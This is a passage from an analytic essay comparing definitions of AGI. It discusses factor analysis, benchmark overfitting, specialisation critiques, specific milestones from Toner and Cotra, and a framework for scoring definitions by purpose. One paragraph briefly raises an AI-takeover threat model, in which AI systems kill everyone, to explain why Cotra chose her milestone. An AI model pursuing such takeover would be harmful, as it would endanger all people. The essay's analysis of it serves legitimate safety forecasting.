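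If one factor explained nearly all the differences between models, a single score would be enough to rank them for most purposes, and there would be little reason to report ten. This would not show that the models had something like human general intelligence, because a common cause such as size or training data could produce the same pattern. Similarly, if we tested children aged 5 to 15 on reading, sprinting and arithmetic, we would find a strong common factor that mostly reflected their age.

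The strength of the factor also depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose each test score is the sum of a part shared by all tests and a separate part with a variance of 1. If the sample covers several years of progress and the shared part has a variance of 9, any two tests will have a correlation of 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. Among models released in the same month, the shared part might have a variance of only 0.25, giving a correlation of 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. A single score would then be much less useful to a buyer choosing among the latest models than the 0.9 correlation suggests.

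A factor analysis could also miss the most serious weakness, the inability to store new memories. If every model scores zero on this ability, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, the scores don't vary and can't correlate with other scores. The analysis might then find one strong general factor even though every model forgets everything between sessions.

### Where task lists fail

Task-based definitions don't need a theory of abilities, but they have other problems. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) points out that nobody can finish a list of everything people can do, and that a large collection of narrow skills could satisfy the definition without being what it was meant to describe. The paper makes similar objections to lists of abilities, which are never complete either.

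Developers can also train systems specifically for the tasks on a list. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that researchers have strong professional reasons to pursue top benchmark scores, even though leaked questions and overfitting make these scores a poor guide to how systems perform in real use. Aguilera Briones adds that the people who claim success can often choose the tasks themselves.

Suppose a company builds 900 narrow programs, each for one task on a public list of 1,000, and adds a menu that selects the right one. The product succeeds on 90% of a random sample from the list. If the list came from a set of 100,000 tasks, and the programs can do nothing else, the product succeeds on only 0.9% of a random sample from the full set. Evaluators could detect this by drawing new tasks after the product is finished. That would be feasible for much office work, where new tasks are plentiful,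 but it costs far more than reusing a list.

### Every ability test consists of tasks

A defender of task-based definitions can reply that nobody observes an ability directly. Hendrycks and colleagues test long-term memory by asking a system to recall a story, and Zhou and colleagues calculate every ability score from answers to benchmark questions. Both kinds of definition therefore rely on task results, and developers can train for a published ability test just as they can for a task list.

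On this reply, an ability score reveals nothing deeper than performance, but it still supports predictions about other tasks. Someone who says a system has a good memory expects it to succeed at other tasks that need memory, while someone who says it can do 85 of an office's 100 tasks need not expect anything about a new task. Evaluators can check the prediction on tasks they didn't use to calculate the score, and its success there is the best measure of what the score adds. In Zhou and colleagues' study, ratings of abilities and other demands usefully improved predictions for short questions, though less so for entirely new benchmarks.

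A second difference would remain even if the predictions were perfect. A list of paid tasks weights each ability only as much as the work requires, while some multi-dimensional definitions require every ability. More testing could not settle which failures matter, as with the invented Systems A and B.

The families also differ over whether unused ability counts. Some people argue that current models already have the raw intelligence for AGI and lack only the right software around them. Todd replies that some of the gaps seem to be in the models' skills, and that AGI doesn't exist until someone builds the software. His test is whether employers would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job. On this view, ability tests help explain why a system fails, but they can't replace a trial of the system people would use.

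### Whether people are general

Both families of definitions usually take people as the example of general intelligence. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reject this starting point. They argue that evolution made people good at a narrow range of tasks that mattered for survival, and that we seem general to ourselves because we can't see which abilities we lack. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, who isn't good at chess compared with an ordinary computer program.

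Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but it hardly affects a definition that requires a system to match what people can do, such as the one by Hendrycks and colleagues. Their tests would be the same if they renamed AGI "human-range AI".

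Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply. They say that what a field calls its goal matters, and that aiming to match people is too limited because there are many valuable tasks people can't do. This is a good reason to want more than AGI, though it doesn't make AGI incoherent.

Their objection to Legg and Hutter's measure is weaker. They say that no agent can perform well across all computable environments because of the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method is best for every problem. But the theorem gives every problem equal weight. Legg and Hutter give much more weight to simple environments, so one agent can do better than another overall.

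As a replacement, Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks. This is close to Chollet's approach, and it avoids rewarding a product made of 900 narrow programs. But someone still has to decide which tasks are important and choose which to test. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise the definition in OpenAI's charter because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks, but their own definition has much the same problem.

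### Dropping AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop treating AGI as the main goal of their field. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. Such talk makes people seem to agree on a goal when they don't, encourages vague experiments, and makes political choices look technical. It also lets money or luck determine what researchers pursue, gives developers an excuse to put off deciding what a system is for, and leaves many affected people and other disciplines out of the discussion. They recommend that the field pursue several specific goals at once and that a wider group of people choose them.

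They accept that careful definitions can help, and credit Morris and colleagues with setting out the disagreements openly. But they think a better definition won't solve the problem, because much of AGI's appeal is that it offers the field a unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also expect Chollet's puzzles to become one more benchmark for companies to top. The publicity for the higher of Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores supports their concern.

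Their argument is persuasive about research goals but less persuasive as a case against defining AGI at all, since companies, investors and journalists will keep using the term and readers need to know what claims about it mean. A cognitive profile without a total score fits much of their advice, because it gives researchers ten specific weaknesses to work on.

AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that declaring AGI has no practical consequences for businesses, policymakers or safety, whatever the definition. If AGI were such a momentous change, its arrival should be obvious. The reaction to Brockman's announcement fits this view fairly well. The main exception is a consequence people create themselves, as OpenAI and Microsoft did by making commercial rights depend on AGI.

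### More specific milestones

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, compares AGI to a cloud. From a distance, it was a useful thing to point at, and small differences between definitions didn't matter. Today's systems are inside the cloud, past some definitions and far short of others, so the word no longer tells a listener what the speaker means. She suggests naming whichever change the speaker has in mind:

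- AI that fully automates AI research
- AI that is as adaptable as people
- AI that no longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else
- AI that is conscious or deserves moral consideration for some other reason.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI, develops the third of these in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Her milestone is a population of AI systems that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to run power stations, mine quartz, make chips, and build the robots that do all this. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten, by early 2036. She chose this milestone because her work concerns whether AI could take over the world, and AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy themselves.

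Cotra's milestone is a demanding task-based definition. It includes physical work and requires enough throughput to replace machines faster than they fail. It depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do, which she considers an advantage because she expects companies to automate their own supply chains quickly. It would be hard to resolve as a forecasting question, since nobody can run the experiment, and she expects a period when it is unclear whether the few remaining human workers are essential.

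Toner's other milestones also run into the problems of defining AGI. "As adaptable as people" needs a reference population and a sample of new tasks, and "fully automates AI research" needs a rule about supervision. But each is clearly connected to a consequence, so people can at least argue about what matters. Todd similarly argues that definitions are useful because they help people identify important concepts. A label is useful if it draws attention to a real change, and several specific labels will usually do that better than "AGI".

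### Judging definitions by their purpose

People judging whether a claim of AGI is true still need a way to choose a definition. Aguilera Briones proposes a framework for choosing one and scores an example of each main kind of definition on five criteria. The example in the first column is his own composite of common claims that AI matches people at most cognitive tasks.

| Criterion | Most cognitive tasks | OpenAI's charter | Google DeepMind's levels | Hendrycks and colleagues | Chollet |
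|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testability: could others run the test and agree on the result? | Partial | Partial | Partial | High | High |
| Breadth: must a system cover many areas fixed in advance, or succeed in unfamiliar conditions? | Low | Partial | High | High | High |
| Autonomy: is it clear whether a system must set its own goals? | Low | Partial | High | Partial | Partial |
| Standard: is it clear whom or what a system must match? | Low | Partial | Partial | High | High |
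| Stability: does the threshold keep the same meaning over time? | Low | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

A definition's autonomy score depends on how clearly it states whether a system must act independently. A definition that explicitly accepts a system that only responds to prompts would score as high as one that explicitly requires independence. Chollet's definition gets only partial marks for stability because the second version of his puzzles was much harder than the first, so scores on the two aren't comparable.

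A sixth criterion, authority, is not scored. It covers who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. Aguilera Briones doesn't treat a financial interest as proof that a definition is wrong. He applies the same questions to himself and discloses that his research programme would benefit if his framework were adopted.

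Two of the high marks he gives the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues look generous. He gives it full credit for testability because human intelligence tests have standard procedures, but Hendrycks and colleagues let graders choose the tests and accept that different people may publish different scores. He also gives it full credit for a clear standard because the well-educated adult is "specified against population norms", but many of the items have no human results. With partial marks for both, the definition would score no better than Google DeepMind's levels on any criterion and worse on autonomy. Other people could use his written rules for awarding marks to check his scores.

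His scores apply only to settling public claims, and he says that other purposes would need different weights.

A developer diagnosing why a system fails needs breadth most of all and doesn't need a verdict. Multi-dimensional definitions are clearly better for this purpose, provided that the developer looks at the separate scores. If a system fails to prepare a price quote, a task list records the failure, but a profile of its abilities might also show that it can't remember the client's last order.

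Aguilera Briones says that a definition used for forecasting should be judged by whether it connects to measurable trends, even if the measure would make a poor public standard. This gives task-based definitions the advantage for now, because several organisations already run the same tests on model after model.

Two companies whose contract depends on AGI need a yes-or-no answer that neither can manipulate, so testability, stability and an independent judge matter more than breadth. A fixed set of private tasks would serve them better than a broad idea of intelligence. OpenAI and Microsoft's agreement was weak on these points. According to public reports that Aguilera Briones cites, the terms in force from 2019 left the initial decision to OpenAI alone, and the companies added outside verification only in 2025. If companies actually want an end date, they can write one into the contract,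 as these two eventually did.

A law meant to prevent harm has to apply before the harm happens, so it should accept some false alarms. Neither family's usual rule for AGI is suitable, because a system could be dangerous long before it had every human ability or could do most jobs. Legislators can still measure abilities separately, but the law should apply when a system crosses any one of the dangerous thresholds.

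Who controls the thresholds also matters more in law than in a private contract, because the people affected can't renegotiate the terms. Aguilera Briones notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both certify their own systems under their safety policies, though Anthropic says it aims for independent external review. Countries that adopt a definition written abroad face a similar problem. He argues that they need enough expertise to challenge the definition, check for themselves whether a system meets it, and refuse later changes, but that they don't need to write their own.
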